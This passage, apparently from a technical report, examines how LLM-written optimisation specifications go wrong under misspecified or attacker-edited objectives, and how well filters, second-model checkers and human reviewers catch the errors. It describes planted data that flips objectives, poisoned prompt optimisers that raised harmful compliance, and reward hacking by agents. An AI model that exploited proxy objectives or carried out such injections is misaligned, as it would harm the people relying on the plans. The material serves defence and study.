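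The conclusion about unlimited harm also requires that the neglected attributes can fall very low. One NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarises the result as, roughly, that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. Deliveries cannot go below zero, so the depot's loss cannot exceed 900. The loss in the paper's own example is also limited. The example models a content recommender with four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being), adds them up to get utility, and caps the sum of their squares at 100. The best total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. Optimising only two of them gives about 7.1 for each and zero for the others, a total of 14.1, so the loss is about 5.9.

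The NeurIPS reviewers also considered it unjustified to assume that utility always rises with every attribute. For example, a hospital with full storage gains nothing from another cylinder. This objection limits how widely the theorem applies, but the exchange behind the theorem only requires that the optimiser can take from something the objective ignores and give to something it counts.

A small error in what the objective rewards can have a similar effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives some credit for reaching an intermediate goal. In its main example, each period spent at the intermediate goal earns a twentieth of the large reward for the final goal. This credit accumulates, while reaching the final goal commits the agent to a long stretch with little reward, so the best policy under the proxy never goes to the final goal.

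Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first keeps every attribute the proxy ignores at its starting value, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. They concede that this is hard to do for a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. A guaranteed minimum is a weaker version of the first remedy, and deleting the minimum removes that protection. In the second remedy, a person revises the objective at regular intervals while the system changes the world slowly. A solver returns a finished plan all at once, so the person can step in only before the depot carries it out or before the next run.

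## How the strength of the optimiser changes the damage

A solver that returns a finished plan all at once is a very strong optimiser, and a weaker one can do less harm when the specification is faulty. Suppose a factory has to choose one of 10,000 weekly schedules. For 9,999 of them, the true profits range from €10 to €99,990 in steps of €10, and the specification's figures are all correct. The remaining schedule runs an old boiler overnight, which would ruin a batch and lose €400,000. Because of a line planted in the equipment file, the specification gives that schedule a profit of €500,000.

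A weak optimiser might draw some schedules at random and keep the one with the highest profit under the specification. The table shows the average results.

| Schedules examined | Chance of choosing the boiler schedule | Reported profit | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 91.3 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 103.0 | 94.0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 139.9 | 49.9 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 500 | −400 |

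Examining more schedules helps at first, because the search finds better ordinary ones. The true profit peaks at 95.6, when the search covers 44 schedules, and then falls as the search finds the boiler schedule more often. The reported profit keeps rising, so it doesn't show that the true profit has started to fall. An exact solver always produces the result in the last row.

### Thoroughness, choice and horizon

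Optimisation pressure means how thoroughly the optimiser searches and how many plans it can choose from. The length of time a plan covers also matters, because errors can add up over it.

The factory table varies only how thorough the search is. An exact solver could find the boiler schedule among millions of others because it can rule out large groups of plans without examining each one, so the number of plans would not protect the factory. There is also no gradual decline to notice, whereas there could have been one during the training run with the GPT-2 sign bug.

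Adding more possible plans can do the same damage, even if the search stays the same. If the factory had no boiler, an exact solver would earn 99.99, but with the boiler as an option it earns −400. As with dropping a constraint, adding options never makes the reported result worse, but when the objective is wrong, the true profit can rise or fall.

A longer horizon lets a small error repeat. Suppose finishing an order earns a fixed payment, and a faulty term adds 1 for every hour the order stays open. The plan with the highest total then finishes the order in the last available hour. An order that could have taken 1 hour finishes 9 hours late in a 10-hour plan and 49 hours late in a 50-hour plan. But a plan with a short horizon, such as a single day, may leave nothing for the next day.

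Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, warn about such repeated bonuses in a setting similar to the optimiser pipeline. A language model writes a scoring function, and a learning agent then looks for behaviour that scores well. In a small navigation game with lava to avoid, the model's first scoring function cut the agent's success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%, although results varied widely between runs. In a game where the agent must find a key and open a door, a scoring function the model revised after short trial runs raised the success rate from 2.3% to 97.6%.

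### When the loss has a ceiling

Some errors do limited damage however strong the search is. Let $f(x)$ be the true cost of plan $x$, let $g(x)$ be its cost in the specification, and let $h(x) = g(x) - f(x)$ be the error. Write $x$ for the plan with the lowest true cost and $y$ for the plan the solver returns. The argument that bounded the damage from shifted weights, where $h(x) = d^\top x$, then gives

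$$f(y) - f(x) \le h(x) - h(y).$$

If the error is at most $e$ in either direction on every allowed plan, the right side is at most $2e$.

If the factory's specification were wrong by at most 2 on every schedule, an exact solver would return a schedule worth at most 4 less than the best one. The loss would reach 4 if schedules worth 100 and 96 both scored 98 and the solver returned the second. A search that stops short of the best score could lose up to that shortfall as well, so a stronger search gives a better guarantee when the error is bounded in this way.

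Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a constant error is harmless however large it is, because it cancels out of $h(x) - h(y)$. *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (2025) proves a version of the bound for health facility planning, with the error expressed as a percentage. If the written value of every plan is within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its true value, an exact solver still achieves at least $(1-\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the best true value, or about 96% for an error of 2%.

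The condition has to hold on every plan, so a small average error is not enough. The boiler schedule is wrong by 900, but the average error over all 10,000 schedules is only 0.09. A tester who checked 100 schedules at random would miss the fault 99 times out of 100, while an exact solver would find it on the first run.

A small shift in a weight usually meets the condition, provided the quantities it multiplies are bounded. A flipped sign meets it only if all the plans cost nearly the same. A dropped constraint does not meet it, because it lets in plans that should be ruled out however little they cost. Such a plan is much like the boiler schedule if we treat it as having a huge true cost that the specification omits.

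### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of what happens when wrong objectives are optimised more strongly. They trained agents by trial and error in simulations of traffic, a COVID response and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine wrong objectives and also scored every agent on the true one. They measured optimisation power as the range of behaviours an agent could effectively search, and varied it mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network.

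For five of the nine objectives, the true score fell as the networks grew, and for four of these the fall was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, the true aim was a short average commute, but the agent's objective rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars onto the highway with little disturbance. Above a certain size, the network stopped its cars on the ramp and never let them merge. The average speed rose because traffic on the highway no longer had to slow down.

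The other four wrong objectives, including one that gave too little weight to health in the COVID simulation, did no harm as the networks grew. Another of the four gave too little weight to smooth movement in Riverraid. Longer training on that objective did lower the true score, after an initial period in which both the true score and the agent's own score rose. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic simulation also lowered the true score, although the agent's own score hardly changed. These results are a good reason to consider network size, training length and fineness of control separately when assessing optimisation pressure.

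In most cases the wrong objective still correlated positively with the true one, even for the agents that did badly, so agreement on ordinary behaviour gives little assurance about the extremes. The abrupt changes described earlier for a linear program happen when a weight crosses a threshold, whereas these agents changed abruptly when their ability to exploit a fixed objective crossed a threshold. An exact solver already exploits its objective as fully as its set of plans allows, so testing the same specification with a weaker search could give a false sense of safety.

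### Overoptimised reward models

The rise and fall in the factory table resembles a pattern that OpenAI researchers measured in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They studied reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences, like the scoring model in the GPT-2 experiment. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate its preferences.

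One way to optimise against such an imitation is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one it scores highest, as the weak optimiser does with schedules. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moved the output from the model's usual behaviour by the KL divergence, the quantity that the penalty in the GPT-2 experiment controlled. With $d$ for its square root, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

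The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the imitation's size and training data. The score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Training the language model against the imitation gave a similar curve, but its formula includes a logarithm. Larger imitations and more data made the decline milder.

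They also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers from the start, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger networks often did more damage. A likely reason for the difference is that a larger language model does not by itself search harder against the reward model, whereas a larger network in the traffic simulation could learn manoeuvres that a small one could not.

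*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a law of the same form also fits training methods that don't use a separate reward model.

 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much pressure a given amount of training data can support, which Gao and colleagues had left open. If $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly like

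$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, optimising harder brings no further gain and may make the result worse. Even squaring the number of comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidate answers per question. For their smallest imitation, the predicted dependence on data explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3%. The safe amount of search therefore depends on the objective's accuracy, but an exact solver has no setting that adjusts the search to match.

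A wrong objective can also waste effort without making anything worse. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised an automated judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new explanations used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

The most pessimistic recent result is theoretical. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable optimiser of a fixed, imperfect objective ends in catastrophe, although random behaviour would be safe. Avoiding this would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. The paper also proves Goldilocks' Law, which states that even an objective that carries little information can do better than no objective if the optimisation pressure is moderate. The proof shows that a suitable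 objective and level of pressure exist, but not how to find them. The catastrophe result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of most others. That assumption fits factory scheduling poorly, because a profit formula with correct prices is right for every schedule.

In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy grade the damage by comparing a result with what would happen if nobody used the system. If the factory's staff would earn 80 on their own, a solver that earns 96 instead of 100 is still worth having, but one that loses 400 is not. They measure how bad a harmful result is by how far it falls towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They don't use the worst possible result as the yardstick because they are concerned with mistaken objectives rather than malicious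 ones. However, the worst possible result is the relevant yardstick when an attacker flips a sign.

### A corrupted score over fifty steps

An attacker can also corrupt an optimiser that works gradually. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) attacked prompt optimisers, which use a language model to repeatedly rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions to raise its score. Each version is the starting point for the next, so an error from one step can persist.

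They ran 50 steps with GPT-4.1, told the optimiser to make the chatbot more helpful, and tested each version on 300 harmful requests. At the start, the chatbot complied with about 7% of them. The table gives the change from that starting rate to the highest rate at any step.

| What the attacker did | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supplied only harmful requests as training data | −2 |
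| Added false scores to the requests | +23 |
| Did the same, with 90% of the training data from a mostly harmless set | +10 |
| Replaced the real score with a measure of harmfulness | +48 |

When the score measured helpfulness, harmful requests alone did not work, because the optimiser made the instructions more cautious in response. Harmful requests alone raised the rate by 18 points when the score measured correctness, and false scores raised it by 48 points. When the attacker replaced the score, a different optimiser gave nearly the same result as the first.

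The damage built up unevenly. With false scores, the rate rose in 44% of steps, compared with 49% in the run where the attack failed, so the size of the rises must have mattered more than their number. The figures are somewhat pessimistic because they use the highest of 50 values, although a developer could happen to stop at the step that produced it. Clearly marking where each request began and ended cut the effect of false scores from 23 points to 7.

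An extraction system that uses scores to tune its own instructions could have the same weakness. A corrupted instruction could affect every later specification, whereas a false price affects only those that use it.

### Limiting the pressure

Searching less strongly can limit the damage from a faulty objective. One method is to **stay near a known plan**, for instance by allowing only schedules that differ from last week's in a few jobs. If last week's schedule left the boiler off and the limit keeps it off, the fault does no harm. However, the limit also rules out good schedules that differ more, and the factory may need one of those when a machine breaks down.

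For language models, the usual way to limit optimisation is to penalise KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on the settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a further weakness. If the objective hugely overrates a few rare outputs, a model can raise its average score by producing them very occasionally, which hardly changes the divergence. Training may not lead to this result, and capping the score prevents it. Limiting how far a plan may move from a known one has a similar weakness, because the specification may greatly overrate a nearby plan.

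Another method is to accept a good-enough plan, such as the first schedule with a reported profit of at least 90. When the specification is right, the factory gives up at most 10 in profit. But the boiler schedule also passes this test, with a reported profit of 500, so the protection depends on the order of the search. A solver that moves towards higher scores may reach the boiler schedule before it stops.

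**Choosing at random among good plans** removes that dependence. Jessica Taylor proposed such a method in 2016 and called it a "quantilizer". If the factory picks at random from the 1,000 schedules with the highest reported profits, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the boiler schedule. The average true profit is 94.5, about 5.5 less than the factory would earn using a solver with a correct specification. In general, picking at random from the best tenth of plans makes any particular plan at most ten times as likely to be chosen as picking from all of them. But the risk recurs with every choice, so a factory that picked from its top 1,000 schedules every day would have a 31% chance of running the boiler at least once in a year. Sensible plans are also hard to draw at random in problems with thousands of variables.

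The most cautious approach is to **optimise for the worst case**. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every objective that has a given correlation $r$ with the written one, measured on the behaviour of a trusted reference agent. They then look for the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these objectives. This is equivalent to maximising

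$$r\,\hat J - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \hat J^2}.$$

Here $\hat J$ is the average score under the written objective, on a scale where the reference agent scores zero, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference. When $r$ is 1, the penalty disappears and the agent optimises only the written objective. A lower $r$ gives more protection but makes less use of the objective, even when the objective is right. In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalised departures from the reference under a single objective.

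The guarantee covers only situations that the reference agent visits, because the correlation contains no information about any others. It also assumes that the true objective has the stated correlation with the written one. An attacker who reverses the whole objective makes that correlation −1, so a method that assumes a positive value offers no guarantee.

All these limits are numbers or records: a maximum distance, a known plan, a passing score, a fraction of plans or a value of $r$. If the language model writes them into the same specification as the prices, an attacker who can change a price may be able to change them too. Raising the maximum distance from 5 to 500 adds two characters and makes the limit useless. Replacing last week's schedule with a forged one leaves the limit in force but centres it on a plan the attacker chose.

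A developer can reduce this risk by setting the limit in code that the language model cannot alter and taking the known plan from a separate record. An attacker can still make changes within the limit. If each day's plan becomes the reference for the next, a rule that no delivery may fall by more than 5% a day still allows a delivery to fall by half in two weeks.

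## What the solver's "optimal" and the output filters check

When a solver reports that a plan is optimal, it has proved that no allowed plan scores better on the specification it received. For a linear program, the proof is a list of numbers, one for each constraint, and a person can check it with a few multiplications.

### What an optimality certificate proves

On the depot's second day, with 70 cylinders, the solver returns the plan (40, 20, 10) at a cost of 550. Any plan costs $900 - 6x_A - 5x_B - x_C$, so we have to show that $6x_A + 5x_B + x_C$ never exceeds 350. Three constraints are enough. Multiply the stock limit by 5, A's upper limit by 1 and C's minimum by 4:

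$$5x_A + 5x_B + 5x_C \le 350, \qquad x_A \le 40, \qquad -4x_C \le -40.$$

Adding the three lines gives $6x_A + 5x_B + x_C \le 350$. Every allowed plan therefore costs at least 550, and the solver's plan costs exactly that. The multipliers 5, 1 and 4 are the shadow prices of the three constraints.

The same argument works for any linear program of the form minimise $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$. Take multipliers $y$ that are not negative and satisfy $A^\top y = -c$. Then every allowed plan $x$ has

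$$c^\top x = -y^\top A x \ge -y^\top b.$$

The right side is a lower bound on the cost of every allowed plan. Finding the multipliers that make this bound as high as possible is another linear program, called the **dual**. If the original problem has a best plan, the two problems have the same best value, so there are always multipliers that prove this plan is optimal. The plan and its multipliers form an **optimality certificate**. If some variables must be whole numbers, the solver keeps dividing the allowed plans into groups and proving a bound for each group, until the lowest bound is within a small tolerance of the cost of the best plan it has found.

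Everything in the proof comes from the specification, so an edited specification has an equally good proof.

| Edit | Cylinders in stock | Plan | Multipliers | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimums dropped | 70 | (40, 30, 0) | Stock limit 1, A's upper limit 5, B's upper limit 4 | No plan that meets the remaining constraints costs less than 510 |
| Shortage charge cut from 10 to 8 | 90 | (40, 30, 10) | A's upper limit 4, B's upper limit 3, C's minimum 1 | No allowed plan costs less than 480 at a charge of 8 |
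| Whole objective reversed | 90 | (20, 15, 10) | Minimums for A, B and C: 6, 5 and 1 | No allowed plan costs more than 695 |

All three proofs are correct. The last one shows that the depot's plan is the most expensive available. A better solver or a tighter tolerance would not help, because the solver has already found the optimum for the objective it was given.

Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* lists the 17 results the commercial solver can return. "Optimal" means that it solved the model to optimality within its tolerances. The others include problems with no allowed plan, objectives that can improve without limit, time and memory limits, and numerical trouble. No code indicates that the model differs from what the user asked for.

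In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li and colleagues ran 6,171 programs written by 11 language models. The solver reported "optimal" for 4,602 of them, but 338 of those (7.3%) returned the wrong optimal value. That count excludes any wrong specification that happened to produce the right value.

### Silent errors and the repair loop

According to Peran and colleagues, sending error messages back to the language model addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. In an extreme case they cite, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote models for problems that combine several requirements, and the solver found a feasible plan for 91.1% of the problems, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct.

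Asking the language model to review its own work helps less with silent errors than with visible ones. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three rounds of self-review on the IndustryOR problems. The reviews fixed 66.7% of the failures in which the program crashed or the solver found no allowed plan, but only 21.4% of those in which the program ran and returned a value. *Opt-Verifier* similarly reports that language models can find errors in solver code but hardly ever find them in the formulation.

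The repair loop can also turn a visible error into a silent one. For example, the oxygen specification with a separate variable for each shortage becomes unbounded when an attacker reverses the shortage charge. A language model that receives the solver's error message might add a sensible-looking rule that no shortage can exceed the hospital's need. The solver then returns (20, 15, 10) with the status "optimal" and a cost of −655. The added rule is true, but it removes the error message without correcting the objective, which still rewards shortages.

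### From "optimal" to "best"

The solver's result holds only for the problem as written, and a plain-language summary can easily omit that condition. If the problem has 70 cylinders and no minimums, a language model might write, "This is the cheapest plan that meets your requirements." That is false, because the planner's requirements include the guaranteed minimum for hospital C. The language model may have had only the status, the cost and the delivery list, none of which reveals the missing rule.

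Language models are also prone to giving incorrect and uninformative explanations of a plan, according to *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), which describes a system that recommends degree plans to students. The system first derives the reasons from the optimisation problem, then has the language model put them into words. This made the explanations significantly more complete and readable.

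*Why Not?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for such explanations. An explanation may cite only constraints that are in the model. If it says a choice is impossible, it must cite enough constraints to rule the choice out, and no unnecessary ones. Under the correct specification, if the planner asks why A and B can't both have all they need on the second day, the answer is that the stock limit and C's minimum together rule it out. Under the edited specification, A and B do get all they need, and the planner might instead ask why C gets nothing. A faithful answer is that a cylinder saves 6 at A, 5 at B and only 1 at C. This is all true of the edited specification, so a faithful explanation could make the wrong plan more convincing.

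A conversation with the system can uncover some problems that a single summary would miss. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), language models played school principals, parents and officials choosing start times for ten San Francisco schools. An optimisation agent found the best schedule for its user in 65% of conversations, compared with 17% when it had only one exchange. The simulated users could object to a schedule they disliked, but only if the fault was visible in it. The researchers could score the schedules because they had written each user's preferences as a formula, which an automatic filter in a real pipeline does not have.

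### What each filter reads

The plan (20, 15, 10) is the only allowed plan when the depot has 45 cylinders, and the most expensive one when it has 90. The plan (40, 30, 0) would be right if hospital C had closed and moved its patients elsewhere. A filter that checks only the delivery list can't distinguish the good and bad versions of each plan, because the numbers are identical. The harm depends on how those numbers relate to what the planner wanted, which isn't in the list.

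The table shows what common filters read and when each edit could show up.

| Filter | What it reads | Flipped sign | Dropped constraint | Shifted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Wording of the plan or summary | No | No | No |
| Format check | Field names, types and layout | No | No | No |
| Range and feasibility check | The plan's numbers and a set of limits | If a number leaves its usual range | If the filter has its own copy of the constraint and the plan breaks it | If a number leaves its usual range |
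| Injection detector | Incoming text | Only through the planted text | Only through the planted text | Only through the planted text |
| Comparison with an expected value | The reported cost | If the cost changes | If the constraint was binding | If the cost changes |
| Second model | The request, the documents and the specification | If it contradicts the text | If it contradicts the text | If it contradicts the text |

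Content moderation checks for things like threats, hate speech or instructions for making weapons. A delivery list contains none of these, only hospital names and whole numbers. A summary that mentions a shortage of medical oxygen might be flagged, but so might the summary of a correct plan on the same day, so a flag would not show that the plan had been altered.

A **format check** confirms that the output has the right shape, such as three deliveries, all numbers. The near targets that Gong and colleagues tested are designed to resemble legitimate answers, so they would often pass. Ordinary mistakes pass too. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) compared three ways for language models to write programs for combinatorial problems. Programs in plain Python, without a dedicated solver, were the most likely to return answers that fitted the required format but failed a verifier. A delivery pipeline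 has a comparable verifier only if somebody writes the rules down separately.

A **feasibility check** has the same weakness if it takes its constraints from the specification, because it then repeats what the solver has already done. With its own copy of the half-need rule, it would reject (40, 30, 0). It could also catch a false stock count if it read the depot's inventory directly. But no feasibility check can detect an edit to the objective alone, since such an edit leaves the feasible region unchanged. For example, both (20, 15, 10) and (40, 30, 10) meet every genuine constraint on the first day.

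**Injection detectors** usually read documents before extraction, though a developer can also run one on the summary. They look for text that tries to direct the model, but ordinary business documents are also full of instructions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) included harmless text about security in its tests of detectors. Two general safety classifiers, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, wrongly flagged 15% and 18% of it, while detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47%. The general classifiers missed far more attacks than the specialised detectors. Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem, because about a third of the harmless texts that the specialised detectors blocked had scored injection probabilities above 0.9. Price lists may cause fewer false alarms than text about security, but a false price contains no instruction for a detector to find. In *PlanFlip* (Wang,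 2026), a keyword filter caught none of the planted text that changed planning agents' goals.

**Comparison with an expected value** works for benchmarks, but *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* points out that a working pipeline can't use it directly, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Even with a known answer, the comparison misses a dropped constraint that is slack that day. It can also raise an alarm when the plan is still correct. For example, reversing C's delivery cost changes the first day's reported cost from 490 to 130, though the plan is still correct. That alarm is useful because the same specification would give a worse plan on the second day.

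**A second model that reads the specification** has the best chance of detecting all three edits, because it can compare the formulas with the words. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on pairs of right and wrong programs for the same problem, to score how faithfully a program represents a problem. When a program scores too low, their system searches for a better formulation. It correctly answered 64.3% of the IndustryOR problems, compared with 59.5% for the strongest competing system.

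Zhou and colleagues first labelled training programs right or wrong by their final value, so a program that lacked a slack constraint could be labelled right. They partly corrected for this by deliberately damaging correct programs and labelling those that still ran as wrong. Whether this is enough depends on how closely the deliberate damage matches what an attacker would do.

### OptArgus and its test sets

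Li and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on how well a second model can read a specification. Their system, OptArgus (May 2026), compares a problem description with the written formulation, and the formulation with the solver code. Its 83 error types fall into four families:

- **Objective errors** (18 types) include a reversed direction, a wrong sign on one term, a missing term and a wrong weight. In one example, a delivery company wants to shorten its longest route, but the model minimises the total distance instead.
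- **Variable errors** (18 types) concern the quantities that the solver can choose. A common one allows fractions of something that comes only in whole units.
- **Constraint errors** (31 types) include missing rules, reversed inequalities and limits that apply to the wrong group of items.
- **Implementation errors** (16 types) arise when the code differs from the formulation. Some occur after the solver has finished, as when a program that plans repeatedly displays the previous run's results.

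A coordinating agent reads each case and sends it to one or more of four specialist agents, each covering one family. A final stage removes duplicates, ranks what remains and reports nothing if no finding has enough support. For comparison, the researchers gave a single agent the same material and list of error types.

They built three test sets. The **clean set**, which measures false alarms, has 484 problems with formulations and code checked by six operations-research experts. The **injected set** has 1,266 cases, each made by putting one deliberate error into a clean case. Only 58 of the 83 error types could be inserted cleanly into these problems. The **natural set** is the 6,292 expert-checked outputs mentioned earlier, which came from 13 language models each attempting all 484 problems.

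In the table, F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the errors and most of its alarms are right. Both systems used DeepSeek-V3.2 unless the table names another language model.

| Test | OptArgus | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cases with no false alarm | 85.3% | 48.3% |
| Injected cases where the first diagnosis named the right family | 76.7% | 72.3% |
| Injected cases where the first diagnosis named the exact error type | 40.3% | 33.9% |
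| The same, with Qwen3-Max-Preview as the language model | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| F1 for any error in natural cases | 0.617 | 0.521 |
| F1 for objective errors in natural cases | 0.541 | 0.404 |

The clearest gain is fewer false alarms. The single agent raised false alarms on more than half of the correct cases, and people would soon learn to ignore a filter like that. The advantage in naming the exact error type almost disappeared with the second language model, so it may not carry over to other models. A filter also doesn't need to pick the exact type out of 83, since an alarm with the wrong label can still help a person find the fault.

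The natural set also shows that outputs with the correct final value can contain errors. Across the 13 models, 4,788 outputs matched the known best value, and experts found errors in 580 of them, or 12.1%. The rate ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained specifically for optimisation. The set excludes some stronger models, such as GPT-5.4, because the problems were too easy for them to make many errors. The rates therefore don't describe the best current models, which may still make such mistakes on harder problems.

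ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B also produced 35 of the 92 objective errors in the natural set. Those 92 are so few among 6,292 cases that a detector could miss all of them and still do well overall. Developers who tune a detector to natural mistakes therefore have little reason to make it good at detecting objective errors, but an attacker can target the objective every time.

Two details of OptArgus suggest that this mismatch could matter. To save effort, the coordinator calls on average fewer than two of the four specialists for a clean case. It chooses them using cues such as a formulation that minimises when the request was to maximise. A shifted weight might give no such cue, so the objective specialist might never read the formula. When the researchers removed the specialists' detailed instructions, the F1 for objective errors fell from 0.541 to 0.020, so finding these errors depends heavily on how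 the instructions are written. The injected set is better balanced, with 271 objective errors, but its headline scores pool all four families.

An attack through the supporting documents is harder to catch. OptArgus treats a specification as correct if the formulation matches the description and the code matches the formulation. If a forged price list puts C's delivery cost at 19, a specification that uses 19 passes both comparisons, and OptArgus would be right to report nothing. The second model needs a source for the price that the attacker can't alter. Withholding the price list from it would not help, because it would then have no way to check any price.

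### When filters work

The solver reports an error when an edit makes the problem unbounded or leaves no allowed plan (infeasible). These errors are reliable warnings, provided that the pipeline stops and a person looks at the cause before a language model repairs the program. Gurobi can also return the combined status "infeasible or unbounded", and it needs another run with a different setting to determine which applies. The difference is a useful clue, because a reversed cost tends to make a problem unbounded, while a reversed limit is more likely to make it infeasible. Dropping a constraint usually allows more plans, so it can prevent an error that the solver would otherwise report, as it does when 40 cylinders are too few to meet the guaranteed minimums.

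Range checks catch crude edits. A delivery problem should never have a negative cost, so even a simple filter would flag the −205 that results from a reversed shortage charge. If the charge had been close to 10 for years, a check on the extracted numbers would stop a charge of 1, but it would miss a fall from 9.1 to 8.9, which is enough to halve C's supply.

Where a cost limit is checked can matter as much as the limit itself. Gurobi lets a developer set a cutoff and reports if the best value is worse. Suppose the depot sets a cutoff of 600 for the second day, when the correct cost is 550. If an attacker changes "minimise" to "maximise", Gurobi treats a higher cost as better, so the plan that costs 695 passes. A separate line of code that raises an alarm whenever the cost exceeds 600 would catch it.

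Comparing a plan with past plans works best for catching large reversals on ordinary days. With 90 cylinders in stock, the depot normally delivers all of them, so a plan that leaves 45 behind would stand out. Errors are harder to catch during a shortage. The correct plan for the second day, (40, 20, 10), delivers 10 fewer cylinders to B and 10 fewer to C than the first day's plan, (40, 30, 20). The plan without minimums, (40, 30, 0), delivers 20 fewer to C. Both differ from the first day's plan by a total of 20 cylinders, so a filter that limits the total change can't tell them apart.

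A separate limit for each hospital works better. If no hospital may lose more than 60% of its supply from one day to the next, the filter accepts the correct plan, in which C loses half, and rejects the one in which C loses everything. But it would also accept (40, 30, 10) on a day with 90 cylinders, when a lowered shortage charge has needlessly halved C's supply. To catch that, the filter would have to check the stock and reject any plan that leaves a hospital short when there is enough for everyone.

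## Why people approve specifications they have not understood

Filters let many edits through, so the last check is often the person who approves the plan. That person may never see the specification, may see it without reading it, or may read it and misjudge it. The remedy depends on which of these happens, since clearer notation can't help someone who never opens the file. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where companies keep records of approvals, and from experiments on formal rules for robots. There seems to be no published experiment in which planners were asked to find an error planted in a linear program.

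### Specifications that nobody sees

In the oxygen pipeline, the planner receives a delivery list and a one-paragraph summary, and has no particular reason to open the specification. Nobody seems to have counted how often users of such systems open it. The way people use coding agents gives some idea of how they behave when looking is optional.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give it more freedom. It is reasonable to trust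 a system more after a run of good results, but a specification without the guaranteed minimums also gives good results until the first shortage.

Code review is a closer comparison, because the reviewer's job is to read what a program will do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the share of code changes that a human reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review had risen from about 19% to 84%.

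Other samples show less of a decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where human reviewers consistently looked at about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found an improvement. The share of agent-written changes that projects accepted without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for changes written by people. The company that He and colleagues studied had a public output target, so it may not be representative of the rest of the industry.

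### Approval without reading

A record of approval shows that somebody clicked a button, but not that they read anything. He et al. therefore separated reviews that included a written comment from silent approvals. Commented reviews fell from about 39% to 21% of all changes, while silent approvals stayed at about 50%. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

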